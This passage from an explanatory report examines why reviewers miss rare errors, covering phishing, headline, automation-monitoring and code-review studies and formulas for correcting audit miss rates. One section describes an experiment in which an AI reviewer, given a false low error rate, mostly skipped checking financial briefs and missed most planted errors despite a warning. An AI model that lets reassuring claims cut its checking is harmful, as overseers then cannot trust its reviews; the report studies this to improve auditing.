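The best correction also depends on how much evidence people share. People looking at the same picture probably notice many of the same features, so nine of their answers are weaker evidence than nine independent ones. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when people share information, the average should move less far from the base rate, and sometimes should move closer to it. A team can estimate the right correction from gold-standard items.

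The experiment can't show whether recalibrating the crowd alone would work as well, because the researchers always recalibrated each person first. It also doesn't show how well the method works for much rarer targets, since 20% of the unlabelled images were blasts.

A team that uses balanced gold-standard items has to adjust the resulting probabilities for the actual prevalence if it wants them to be accurate. A formula fitted at 50% prevalence assumes that half of the items are targets. If it gives a probability of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. At 20% prevalence, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Even so, the labels with crowd recalibration were the best calibrated in both conditions of the experiment.

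### Classifiers trained on the labels

Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and scored them against the true answers on images left out of the training. The classifiers largely reproduced the differences between the labels. Those trained on labels from the 20% condition missed more blasts and raised slightly fewer false alarms than those trained on labels from the 50% condition. Within the 20% condition, training on averaged probabilities led to fewer misses than training on yes/no answers, and training on labels with crowd recalibration led to the fewest.

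The classifiers didn't reproduce all of the labellers' misses. Those trained on yes/no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels themselves. Classifiers trained on the other labels from that condition also missed slightly fewer blasts than their labels did, except those trained on labels with only individual recalibration.

However, the classifiers' probabilities were less accurate in every case than the labels they were trained on. The researchers measured this by grouping images with similar probabilities and comparing the average probability in each group with the actual share of blasts. Crowd recalibration still made the classifiers' gap much smaller than it was with the other labels. Someone who relies on a classifier's probabilities may therefore need to recalibrate the classifier as well.

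*Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, which also used DiagnosUs data, reports that training on recalibrated probabilities made classifiers more accurate and brought them closer to expert judgements. It also reports a trade-off between a classifier's calibration and how closely its uncertainty matched people's.

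## Tests with emails, code, automation and AI drafts

The low-prevalence effect probably extends to reading, but there is much less evidence for this than for visual search. Researchers have varied how common phishing emails and false headlines are, with mixed results. There seems to be no such experiment for code review, and the most relevant test with AI drafts used an AI reviewer instead of people.

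### Phishing emails

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into giving away passwords or other private information. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with sensitive personal data. Each person handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, much as detection did in the phone game. At 1%, though, each person received only three attacks, so individual miss rates could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

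Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". Better spam filters make attacks rarer, which makes people worse at catching the ones that get through. But the number of missed attacks can fall even as the share missed rises. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails are attacks and staff miss 20% of them, so 10 succeed. If a filter removes 40 of the attacks, at most 10 can succeed, even if staff miss every one. When a filter makes attacks five times rarer, more attacks succeed only if the miss rate rises more than fivefold.

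Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, had people sort emails into legitimate and not legitimate. In one of their three experiments, people became worse at telling phishing from ordinary emails (lower sensitivity, or d') when phishing was rare. Detection was close to chance in all three experiments, although people felt confident in their answers.

A loss of sensitivity is worse news for a team than a stricter criterion. In this example, a reviewer starts with a d' of 2 and a criterion at the midpoint:

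| | d' | c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are common | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Errors are rare, and only the criterion rises | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Errors are rare, the criterion rises and sensitivity falls | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 11% |

If only the criterion has moved, the team can ask reviewers to flag more items and return to a 16% miss rate with 16% false alarms. If d' has dropped to 1.5, returning to a 16% miss rate means wrongly flagging 31% of the clean items. In that case, a team that measured d' while errors were common and assumed it stayed the same would also underestimate the miss rate in ordinary work, predicting 31% when the true rate is 40%.

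The cause of the drop in d' affects what a team can do about it. Someone who expects ordinary emails may not check the sender's address, and so never sees the evidence. If stopping early in this way lowered the measured d', more thorough reading would reverse the drop.

In a master's thesis at San Jose State University, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect with real emails, and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. The groups didn't differ significantly in sensitivity, criterion or miss rate. This isn't strong evidence of no effect, because people in the 1% group saw so few phishing emails that chance would strongly influence their miss rates. Wei also points out that the study didn't account for how well people knew English.

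Different tasks may explain some of the disagreement. In *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis treat deciding whether an email is phishing and deciding what to do with it as separate tasks. Wei's participants had to judge every email, which kept phishing in mind. Sawyer and Hancock's participants had other work to do, so they could more easily forget about attacks. But Sarno and Neider also asked for a judgement on every email and still found an effect, so the difference in tasks can't be the whole explanation.

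### True and false headlines

Judging whether a headline is true is closer to checking a document, because people have to compare a claim with what they know. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports a large preregistered experiment, and a replication with incentives, in which people saw news feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. The split was 80% to 20% in either direction, according to *The news we use*, a review of studies on fake news by Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2026).

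People made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type of headline was rarer in their feed, true or false. They made fewer errors on the common type. In the researchers' model, this happens because people start with a hunch about whether a headline is true, and they adjust that hunch to the feed before they think about any particular claim. The adjusted hunch resembles the shifted starting point that Peltier and Becker proposed for visual search.

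In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, a thesis on the same kind of experiment, Orchinik (2024) found that the hunch also persisted in new settings. A reviewer who moves from a reliable AI system to an unreliable one might therefore stay too trusting for a while, though it is unclear how long.

Another large study seems to contradict this. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) ran two online experiments with 2,735 Americans, in which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% of the headlines were false. Webster and colleagues report that the proportion didn't affect how well people told true headlines from false ones. More false headlines did lower people's trust in the media and make them overconfident about spotting fakes.

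The two results can both be right. The errors in the feed experiment look like a change in criterion rather than sensitivity, since people gained on one type of headline what they lost on the other. The title of an earlier version by Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023) included the claim that exposure to more false news "fuels skepticism in news judgment", which would be a criterion shift in the expected direction. The published title mentions overconfidence instead, so the evidence for that shift may be weaker. People also had little time to adapt. The 2023 version gives 49,158 observations, or about 18 headlines per person, so someone in the 17% condition saw only three false ones.

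Most research on fake news can't help settle the matter, because it uses a single, artificial proportion of fake items. Webster and colleagues reviewed 881 studies, 542 of which showed people both real and fake news. Of those, 315 used equal numbers, and only 71 used more real items than fake ones, as on social media. If the feed experiment's result holds, tests with equal numbers make people look better at catching false news than they are in daily life.

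People in headline experiments also mostly judge quickly and from memory, so the results are weak evidence about whether a reviewer would open a source to check a figure. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd measured checking more directly in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, although their 122 participants were aged four to seven. The more false statements the children had heard, the more evidence they looked at before deciding on a claim about something new. Children who had heard false statements were also better able to catch misinformation.

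The children's extra checking spread to a new subject, which is relevant to audits. In the experiments with probe trials, by contrast, frequent Ts didn't help people find Os. A reviewer who keeps finding wrong figures may conclude that the whole draft is unreliable and check its quotations too, whereas finding a T in a letter search is no reason to doubt anything else. If adults do what the children did, planting one kind of error could lower the miss rate for every kind. The planted errors would have to be "detectable", as the paper's title specifies, because an error that nobody notices can't make anyone more suspicious.

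### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People who monitor automated systems face a similar problem to people who review good drafts, because the system is nearly always right. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people watch three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of people caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm.

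These high miss rates are only indirect evidence of a low-prevalence effect, because there was no comparison with a system that failed often. The mistakes may have been hard to see. The gap between 34% and 67% suggests that people notice a wrong claim more easily than a missing one. A reviewer of AI drafts might likewise catch an invented fact but overlook an omitted warning.

Trust in the automation rose among people who didn't notice the failures and fell among those who did. This could make a high miss rate persist, because a reviewer who misses an error thinks the draft is clean, trusts the system more, and has less reason to check the next draft carefully.

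Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, varied how often failures occurred. Ten pilots each made 32 test landings in a NASA motion simulator. A thruster or the radar failed in 25% of the landings for five pilots and in 75% for the other five. The pilots flew half the landings by hand and left the other half to an autopilot. To score a hit, a pilot had to notice the failure and identify whether it was in a thruster or the radar.

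| | Failures in 25% of landings | Failures in 75% of landings |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate with autopilot | 83% | 93% |
| Hit rate by hand | 78% | 92% |
| False alarm rate with autopilot | 12% | 13% |
| False alarm rate by hand | 26% | 15% |

On these figures, pilots missed about 20% of the failures when they were less common and 7–8% when they were more common. The paper's text gives an average hit rate of 87.5% for the 25% group, which doesn't match the rates in the table. Sensitivity was significantly lower in the 25% group, while the criterion hardly differed. If only the criterion had shifted, there would have been fewer false alarms when failures were rarer, but false alarms didn't fall.

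Sensitivity dropped in two studies, this one and Sarno and Neider's, that used tasks other than searching a picture for an object. But the evidence from the simulator is weak. With five pilots per group, one or two unusually skilled people could produce the difference, and the p value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Pilots in the 75% group also had more practice at recognising failures, because they met 24 during the test while the 25% group met 8. Failures were also far from rare in the 25% group.

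The thruster and the radar failed, but the automation itself was always right, so the experiment also didn't test how well people check a machine's work. Marquez and Ramirez conclude that trainers should assess failure detection at both high and low failure rates, and this still applies to audits.

### Code and other expert reading

No experiment seems to have varied how common bugs are in a code reviewer's work. The studies described here don't test proofreading or checking arguments either. The evidence for code is indirect and mostly concerns which bugs reviewers miss.

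Some kinds of bugs can be rare enough for the effect to matter. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, collected 404,878 code review requests from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They identified 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw and 374 in which a flaw got through, together about 0.2% of the requests. The true share must be higher, because the researchers found the caught flaws by searching comments for keywords and the missed ones through later bug reports, and both methods overlook some flaws.

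For the same reason, 374 out of 890, or 42%, isn't a miss rate. The two groups come from different sources, and each source covers an unknown share of its flaws.

Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a security flaw, which surprised the researchers. This looks like a low-prevalence effect, since years of reviewing mostly clean code could have taught them to expect no flaws. But reviewers weren't assigned at random, and experienced developers may get more complicated changes to review. Reviewers were also more likely to catch a flaw in a change meant to fix a bug, perhaps because a bug fix suggests the code has problems, though such changes may differ in other ways too.

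The evidence that expert readers miss more when they check less is somewhat better. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. If rare errors lead reviewers to spend less time on each document, as Lijo's model predicts, their miss rate should rise for the same reason. Naito also states that people disproportionately miss rare errors in AI output, but relies on earlier research for this and offers no new data.

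### Why documents aren't like pictures

In most laboratory searches, a display has one target or none, people know what the target looks like, and nobody disputes the answer. Documents and code often meet none of these conditions, so it is hard to predict how large the effect will be there.

A single document can have several errors, which complicates these tests. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a code change with two bugs. One was a mishandled unusual case and the other was a missing "break" statement. The order of the files decided which bug a reviewer saw first.

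| | Found when shown first | Found when shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner-case bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing-break bug | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The effect of position was statistically significant only for the corner-case bug. Reviewers generally didn't think position had mattered. The results don't fit the explanation that people stop looking once they find one bug. Among reviewers who saw the corner-case bug first, 44% of those who found it went on to find the other bug, compared with 41% of those who missed it. Declining attention, or reviewers quitting partway through regardless of what they had found, would explain the pattern better.

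The miss rate in these results also depends on whether a team counts flawed changes or individual bugs. Thirty of the 106 people found neither bug, so the group passed 28% of the flawed changes as clean. But it missed 110 of the 212 bugs, or 52%. The two measures are the same in an audit that plants one flaw per document, but they can differ in real documents with several errors.

Prevalence has the same ambiguity. If 1% of the claims in a set of reports are wrong, independently of each other, and each report has 100 claims, then about 63% of the reports have at least one error. A reviewer of these reports finds something wrong in most of them but looks at 99 correct claims for every wrong one. Nobody seems to know which of the two prevalences shapes the reviewer's expectations. It also isn't always clear what belongs in the denominator, because many sentences in a report can't be true or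 false. In *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*, researchers lowered the share of false posts from 20% to 12.5% by adding social posts of this kind.

Reviewers also can't know beforehand what kind of error to look for. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) sorted 187 bugs that reviewers had missed in 77 software projects into ten categories. Naito compares a reviewer of AI text with someone reading a thermometer, who already knows that the number is a temperature. The reviewer must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion, a narrative or a calculation, because each needs a different check. A reviewer who mistakes an inference for a reported fact may apply the wrong check and miss that the inference doesn't follow.

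Training people on one kind of error may not help with others. Webster and colleagues describe research on courses that teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as emotional language. The courses helped with headlines that researchers had written to display those techniques, but had no effect on real headlines or on invented ones that used other techniques.

In the Chromium OS data, reviewers were more likely to catch flaws that showed up within a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, than flaws they could find only by running the code or understanding a larger part of it, such as mistakes in how the system manages logins. An eye-tracking study would count a miss of the second kind as an identification error, since the reviewer may well have read the faulty line. Reading other files might help the reviewer recognize the flaw, but looking longer at the same line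 wouldn't.

Signal detection theory also predicts that when errors are rare, misses rise more for errors this hard to spot. Visual search studies would then underestimate the rise in documents, but no experiment with documents has tested this prediction.

People may also disagree about whether something is an error. Webster and colleagues distinguish claims that are demonstrably false from claims that contradict a scientific consensus and claims that remain unresolved, such as the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Commentators have labelled all three kinds false. A team will probably plant demonstrably false claims, because it needs to know the right answer, so its miss rate will apply only to clear-cut errors. For disputed errors, low prevalence could raise or lower the miss rate, because people sometimes widen a vague category as its members become rare.

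### People and AI reviewers checking AI drafts

People who use AI drafts seem to let errors through, but the evidence doesn't show whether this is because they expect few errors. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, and they took 37.7 minutes on average. With GPT-4, 70.6% got it right, in an average of 30.9 minutes. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, 60.0% got it right, in an average of 26.2 minutes.

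Lijo's model predicts that people who trust a draft too much will work faster and make more mistakes. It predicts the same for people who judge the draft correctly but don't lose much if they get the answer wrong, as may be the case in an experiment. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling participants how often the AI errs on the task, or by changing how much they lose for a wrong answer.

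Lijo ran a test of this kind on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. In some briefs, Lijo planted one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The companies published their accounts after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer's training couldn't have supplied the correct figures.

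The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and Lijo counted the lookups. According to the reviewer's instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and an error that reached the client would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts have an error (27 minutes / 600 minutes).

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it did roughly this calculation. At a rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the drafts. At 5%, where the costs of checking and not checking are nearly equal, it checked everything in 54% of them. At 10% and above, it always checked everything. It almost never checked only some of the figures, making either no lookups or nine in 96% of the reviews.

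This differs from Lijo's formula for the best stopping time, in which checking grows gradually with the error rate. Partial checks still helped in a separate test where every draft had an error. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine. A single lookup landed on the wrong figure about twice as often as a random choice would, so the reviewer had some idea of which figures looked suspicious.

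Lijo then misled the reviewer about the error rate. The same 40 drafts, 12 of them with an error, went to reviewers given different information:

| What the reviewer read about the drafts | Average lookups | Errors missed | Briefs sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% have an error (true) | About 9 | 0 of 12 | 0% |
| 3% have an error (false) | 1.85 | 9 of 12 | 22.5% |
| 3% have an error, but treat such claims as unverified | 2.05 | 7 of 12 | 17.5% |

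The 22.5% is a share of all briefs, which corresponds to a 75% miss rate on the flawed ones. Reviewers who believed the 3% figure made no lookups in 29 of the 40 drafts. By the times given in the instructions, they saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

All of the extra misses came from checking less. In all 20 cases where a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. In visual search terms, the extra misses were search errors, and there was no sign that the reviewer demanded more evidence once it had looked. A wrong figure is easy to recognize at that point, though, because the reviewer only has to compare two numbers.

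The warning barely helped. In 26 of the 40 drafts, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites two other 2026 studies of AI judges with similar results. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that earlier scores still influenced AI judges after a warning to disregard them. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that AI code reviewers missed more when the accompanying information was misleadingly reassuring, and that removing this information restored detection. These studies don't test prevalence either, because both concern what a model reads about the item it is judging. They do suggest that leaving out a claim about reliability is safer than warning the model about it.

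### What the AI experiment leaves open

Lijo changed what the reviewer believed about the error rate but kept the actual rate at 30%. The experiment therefore shows that a low expected rate can cause misses, but not what happens when errors really are rare. The part with true error rates gives no usable miss rate at 2% or 5%, because none of the drafts at 2% had an error and only one at 5% did. A reviewer that skips three quarters of the drafts would presumably miss most of the errors in them, but Lijo didn't measure this.

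The low-prevalence effect in people also depends on experience. This AI reviewer did each review in a separate session, so it never saw a long run of clean drafts. Such a reviewer can get information about the error rate only from its instructions or the draft itself. Planting errors in some drafts therefore shouldn't change its miss rate on others, which would make it easier to audit than a person. This might not hold for an AI reviewer that remembers earlier drafts or checks many in one session.

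The reviewer was also right not to check, given what it had read. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check loses 18 minutes on average, while a full check takes 27. Lijo points out that a model that does the arithmetic in its instructions is just following them. Lijo tested only one reviewer, and another model, or instructions without time figures, might have produced different behaviour.

The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. Some used a figure from another company in the same brief, so the wrong figure appeared twice. The reviewer caught 89% of these errors when it could make one to nine lookups, but only 44–67% of the other kinds. Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with real ones, but the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

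## Converting a measured miss rate to the natural prevalence

A miss rate measured with planted flaws can be right for the seeded batch but too low for ordinary work. A team can try to correct the rate by assuming that reviewers keep the same skill but need more evidence before reporting a flaw when flaws are rare, or by measuring misses at several prevalences and extending the trend. The team can also leave the rate uncorrected and treat it as a minimum. In the main example below, a measured miss rate of 20% becomes about 42% in ordinary work, but other plausible assumptions give anything from 20% to 67%.

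### The seeded batch and ordinary work

Suppose a team has 1,000 answers, 10 of which have a real flaw, and plants one flaw in each of 190 clean ones. Prevalence rises from 1% to 20%. The reviewers catch 152 of the 190 planted flaws and 8 of the 10 real ones, so they miss 20% of both. They also wrongly flag 5% of the remaining clean answers.

The team does not need to correct the measured miss rate to work out how many real flaws are left in this batch. The seeding formula gives 8 / 0.80 = 10 real flaws, so two are left.

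The team then stops planting errors, and the reviewers find 30 real errors in the next 5,200 answers. With a miss rate of 20%, the total would be 30 / 0.80 = 37.5 errors, which leaves 7.5 unfound. But that calculation assumes that the reviewers' miss rate is no higher at 1% prevalence than it was at 20% prevalence.

### Same skill, stricter criterion

One correction keeps d' fixed and raises the criterion c by some share of the shift that an ideal observer would make:

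new c = old c + w × [ln((1 − p₁) / p₁) − ln((1 − p₀) / p₀)] / d'

Here p₀ is the prevalence in the seeded batch, p₁ is the natural prevalence, and w is the share of the ideal shift that people make. The formula doesn't include the cost of a miss, because that cost changes the best criterion by the same amount at both prevalences. If w is one half, the calculation goes like this:

1. A miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5% give a d' of 2.49 and a c of 0.40.
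2. The odds that an answer is clean rise from 4 to 1 to 99 to 1, so the ideal shift is (4.60 − 1.39) / 2.49, or 1.29.
3. Half of that is 0.65, which raises c to 1.05.
4. The new miss rate is Φ(1.05 − 2.49/2), or about 42%. The new false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1.05 + 2.49/2), or about 1.1%.

The estimated total is then 30 / 0.58, or about 52 errors, which leaves 22 unfound instead of 7.5.

The team also needs the natural prevalence. The seeded batch provides an estimate, 10 real flaws in 1,000 answers, but a rough one because reviewers found only eight of them. Fortunately, the exact value matters less than w does. If the true prevalence were 0.5%, the predicted miss rate would be 48%, and if it were 2%, the rate would be 37%. Changing w has a larger effect:

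| Share of the ideal shift (w) | Miss rate at 1% prevalence | False alarm rate | Errors left after reviewers find 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 2.5% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 1.1% | 22 |
| 0.75 | 55% | 0.4% | 37 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.2% | 62 |

### How far people move their criterion

The value of one half is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 319 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. In some conditions, a cue said that one side was three times as likely to be right. In others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. An ideal observer would respond to both cues in the same way. The median criterion moved 70–79% as far as the median ideal criterion for likelihood cues, but only 28–41% as far for reward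 cues.

A change in prevalence is more like the cue about likelihood, which suggests a w of about three quarters. But people in this experiment read the odds on the screen, whereas reviewers usually have to infer them. The likelihood cue was also exaggerated, since the favoured side was right on only 66% of trials. Relative to the true odds, people moved 15–30% too far. They seem to have followed the odds they read, since they got no feedback that could have corrected them. The odds in the answer-checking example also change about 25-fold, much more than threefold.

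Inspection tasks also suggest a partial shift in the criterion. *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* describes an experiment in which ten people checked the numbers on computer-generated images of chips under different defect rates and payoffs. In the best-fitting model, people maximised their expected gain, but with a criterion that moved less than it should.

People looking for a rare target in *When visual search target is rare* had a stricter criterion than the ideal one. This can be true even if they moved their criterion too little as prevalence fell. The students who looked for a T among Ls in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* missed 42% of targets at 50% prevalence and 60% at 10%. Their average rates imply that c rose from 0.93 to 1.45, while the ideal value rose from 0 to about 0.9. Their criterion was too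 strict at both prevalences, but it moved only about 56% as far as the ideal one.

People may not shift their criterion at all if they don't realise that prevalence has changed. Embrey (1976), a thesis on industrial inspection, found that people adjusted their criterion when the defect rate changed between sessions if they got feedback, and when it changed within a session if they had advance warning. In an unannounced audit without feedback, reviewers might therefore keep the criterion they use in ordinary work, in which case w is zero and the measured 20% needs no correction.

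### Using false alarms instead of guessing

A team can avoid guessing w by measuring the false alarm rate in ordinary work. Someone has to check which flags are correct anyway, because the seeding formula counts only real errors. If d' is constant, the hit rate H follows from the false alarm rate F:

z(H) = d' + z(F)

Suppose the reviewers raised 57 false alarms among the roughly 5,150 clean answers in the later work. F is then 1.1%, and the predicted miss rate is again 42%. Chance variation in the false-alarm count alone gives a 95% interval of about 38% to 46%. The real uncertainty is larger because the team also had to estimate d'.

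Some of the experiments described earlier can test both versions of this correction. The predictions below use only the average miss and false alarm rates at 50% prevalence, plus either a w of one half or the false alarm rate at the lower prevalence:

| Task | Lower prevalence | Predicted miss rate, w = 0.5 | Predicted miss rate from false alarms | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T among Ls | 10% | 61% | 65% | 60% |
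| Tools, without filming | 2% | 17% | 36% | 33% |
| Mammograms | 1% | 54% | 17% | 30% |

When w is one half, the prediction is almost exact for the letters, half the true value for Miyazaki's tool search, and nearly twice the true value for the mammograms. The students looking for tools moved their criterion by about the full ideal distance, while the radiologists moved theirs by about 15% of it.

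The prediction from false alarms is closer for the tools and the mammograms, but it still does not account for almost half of the radiologists' errors. The radiologists' d' may have been lower in the clinic, or the small sample may be misleading. For the tools, the false alarm rate of 0.1% is rounded and could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the predicted miss rate could be anywhere from 31% to 43%.

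### If d' isn't constant

So far, the correction has relied on the two bell curves being equally wide. If they aren't, d' changes with the cutoff.

Researchers can check this by plotting z(H) against z(F) as the cutoff moves. Under signal detection theory the points form a straight line, and its slope s is the spread of the clean items divided by the spread of the flawed ones. A slope of 1 means equal spreads. The correction then becomes:

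z(H in ordinary work) = z(H in the seeded batch) + s × [z(F in ordinary work) − z(F in the seeded batch)]

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports slopes of about 0.5 to 0.6 for professional airport screeners, possibly because some forbidden items are much harder to recognise than others, which widens the curve for bags that contain one. The same could be true of errors in documents.

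In one of its experiments, 31 screeners judged some bags as they would at work and others under a stricter rule, which was to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Half of the forbidden items were new to them. The rule raised both hits and false alarms among the 21 screeners who followed it. Their rates under that rule can be used to predict their misses in normal judgements, where they wrongly stopped 9% of bags instead of 25%:

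| | Predicted miss rate, s = 1 | Predicted miss rate, s = 0.6 | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| New items | 54% | 44% | 42% |

A slope of 0.6 clearly predicts better here. Eye tracking showed no reliable change in how often people looked at the forbidden items, so the instruction seems to have changed their decisions more than their searching. That makes this a fair test of the formula, but not of what happens when low prevalence also makes people stop searching early.

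In the answer-checking example, if false alarms drop from 5% to 1.1%, a slope of 0.6 gives a miss rate of 32% instead of 42%, and a slope of 0.5 gives 30%. The slope depends on the task. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of confidence in visual judgements, found a median slope of 0.86 in a simple detection task, which would give 39%. A team can estimate the slope for its own reviewers by asking how confident they are in each decision.

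Real losses of sensitivity have the opposite effect. If d' fell from 2.49 to 2.2 as errors became rare, and false alarms again dropped to 1.1%, the miss rate would be 54%. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable average change in d' for visual search, but one of the phishing experiments did find a drop. *You shall not pass*, the fake ID study, also found a smaller partial area under the ROC curve at low prevalence. This suggests that people became worse at telling matching faces from mismatched ones, apart from any change in criterion.

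The correction also can't separate early quitting from greater strictness, since both reduce hits and false alarms.

### Extending a trend from several prevalences

A team can avoid assumptions about d' and c by measuring the miss rate at several prevalences and fitting a curve. In the 2005 tool search, for example, the miss rate was 7% at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. These points lie almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of prevalence. The miss rate rises by 13 to 14 percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence, and extending the line to 0.1% prevalence gives a miss rate of about 43%.

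The phone game supports a logarithmic curve, since Mitroff and Biggs found a close fit between the detection rate and the logarithm of an item's frequency. But three points can't distinguish a straight line from other curves that also fit well. The alternatives below use z or the log odds of the miss rate, so the predictions can't exceed 100%:

| What rises in a straight line | Fitted miss rates at 50%, 10% and 1% | Prediction at 0.1% |
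|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 7%, 16%, 30% | 43% |
| z(miss rate) | 7%, 15%, 31% | 52% |
| Log odds of the miss rate | 8%, 14%, 31% | 55% |

All three curves are within about two percentage points of the data, yet their predictions at 0.1% differ by 12 points.

The steepness also varies between tasks. In Miyazaki's tool search, the miss rate rose by about 19 points per tenfold drop in prevalence, and in the search for a T among Ls it rose by about 26. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, but 25% when 25 appeared. That is about 18 points per tenfold drop, even though most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. If the miss rate were 30% at 1% prevalence, slopes between 13 and 26 points would give a rate of 43% to 56% at 0.1% prevalence.

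Random error in an audit makes the converted miss rate much less certain. Suppose a team reviews 3,500 answers in three batches, each with 100 flawed answers, at prevalences of 5%, 10% and 20%. The reviewers miss 28%, 24% and 20% of the flawed answers. A straight line fitted to the miss rate against the logarithm of prevalence predicts a miss rate of about 37% at 1%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 58%. The interval is wide because the three prevalences are so close together that small errors in the measured rates greatly change the slope. It also leaves out any uncertainty about whether the line stays straight down to 1%.

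Unlike the criterion formula, a fitted curve works whether reviewers miss more because they are stricter about what they flag, less sensitive or quicker to stop, and even if the two bell curves have different widths, as long as the trend continues to the natural prevalence. The team has to use the same mix of flaws in every batch and keep fatigue and practice from affecting some batches more than others. Each batch's prevalence should include real flaws as well as planted ones, which matters most at low seeding rates.

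Reviewers also need to adapt to each prevalence. If they don't notice the change, the miss rate will be the same in every batch. A flat line could mean that they kept their ordinary habits throughout, in which case the measured rate applies to ordinary work. But if they started with the batch that had the most flaws and received feedback, they might carry a lenient criterion into the later batches. The line would then be flat even though they would miss more in ordinary work. Wolfe found this kind of carry-over with skin lesions.

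The right prevalence to use isn't always obvious, either. Mitroff and Biggs note that about 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it, architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Likewise, errors of some kind might appear in 1% of answers but invented quotations in only 0.1%. If reviewers respond to how rare each kind is, a curve based on all errors together will underestimate how many invented quotations they miss.

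### When the measured rate isn't even a minimum

The most cautious option is to leave the measured miss rate uncorrected and say that reviewers miss at least 20% of errors in ordinary work. This requires no estimate of d', the natural prevalence or the slope of a curve. If reviewers find 30 errors, at least 7.5 more should remain.

Chance alone can make this minimum too high. The reviewers missed 38 of the 190 planted flaws, which gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. A safer minimum is therefore a miss rate of 15%, which would mean about 5 errors are left.

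There are also several ways in which the true rate in ordinary work could be lower than the one in the audit:

- **The prevalence effect reverses.** In *Hip fracture or not?*, people without medical expertise were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts showed the usual effect. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a reversal also appeared with the coloured dots. It may be most likely when reviewers get no feedback and the standard for an error is vague.
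- **The planted flaws are harder to find than real ones.** This could happen if the team deliberately makes them subtle, or plants only omissions while most real flaws are wrong facts.
- **The audit makes reviewing harder.** If reviewers have to check extra answers in the same number of hours, or work longer sessions, they may miss more than usual.
- **The audit trains the reviewers.** If they learn afterwards which planted flaws they missed, they may catch more in later work than they did during the audit.

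In the first case, the other corrections can also adjust the miss rate in the wrong direction. The formula with a positive w always predicts more misses at lower prevalence, even for reviewers who become more lenient. A curve could show a reversal, but only one that occurs within the range of prevalences the team tested.

### Different reviewers, different flaws

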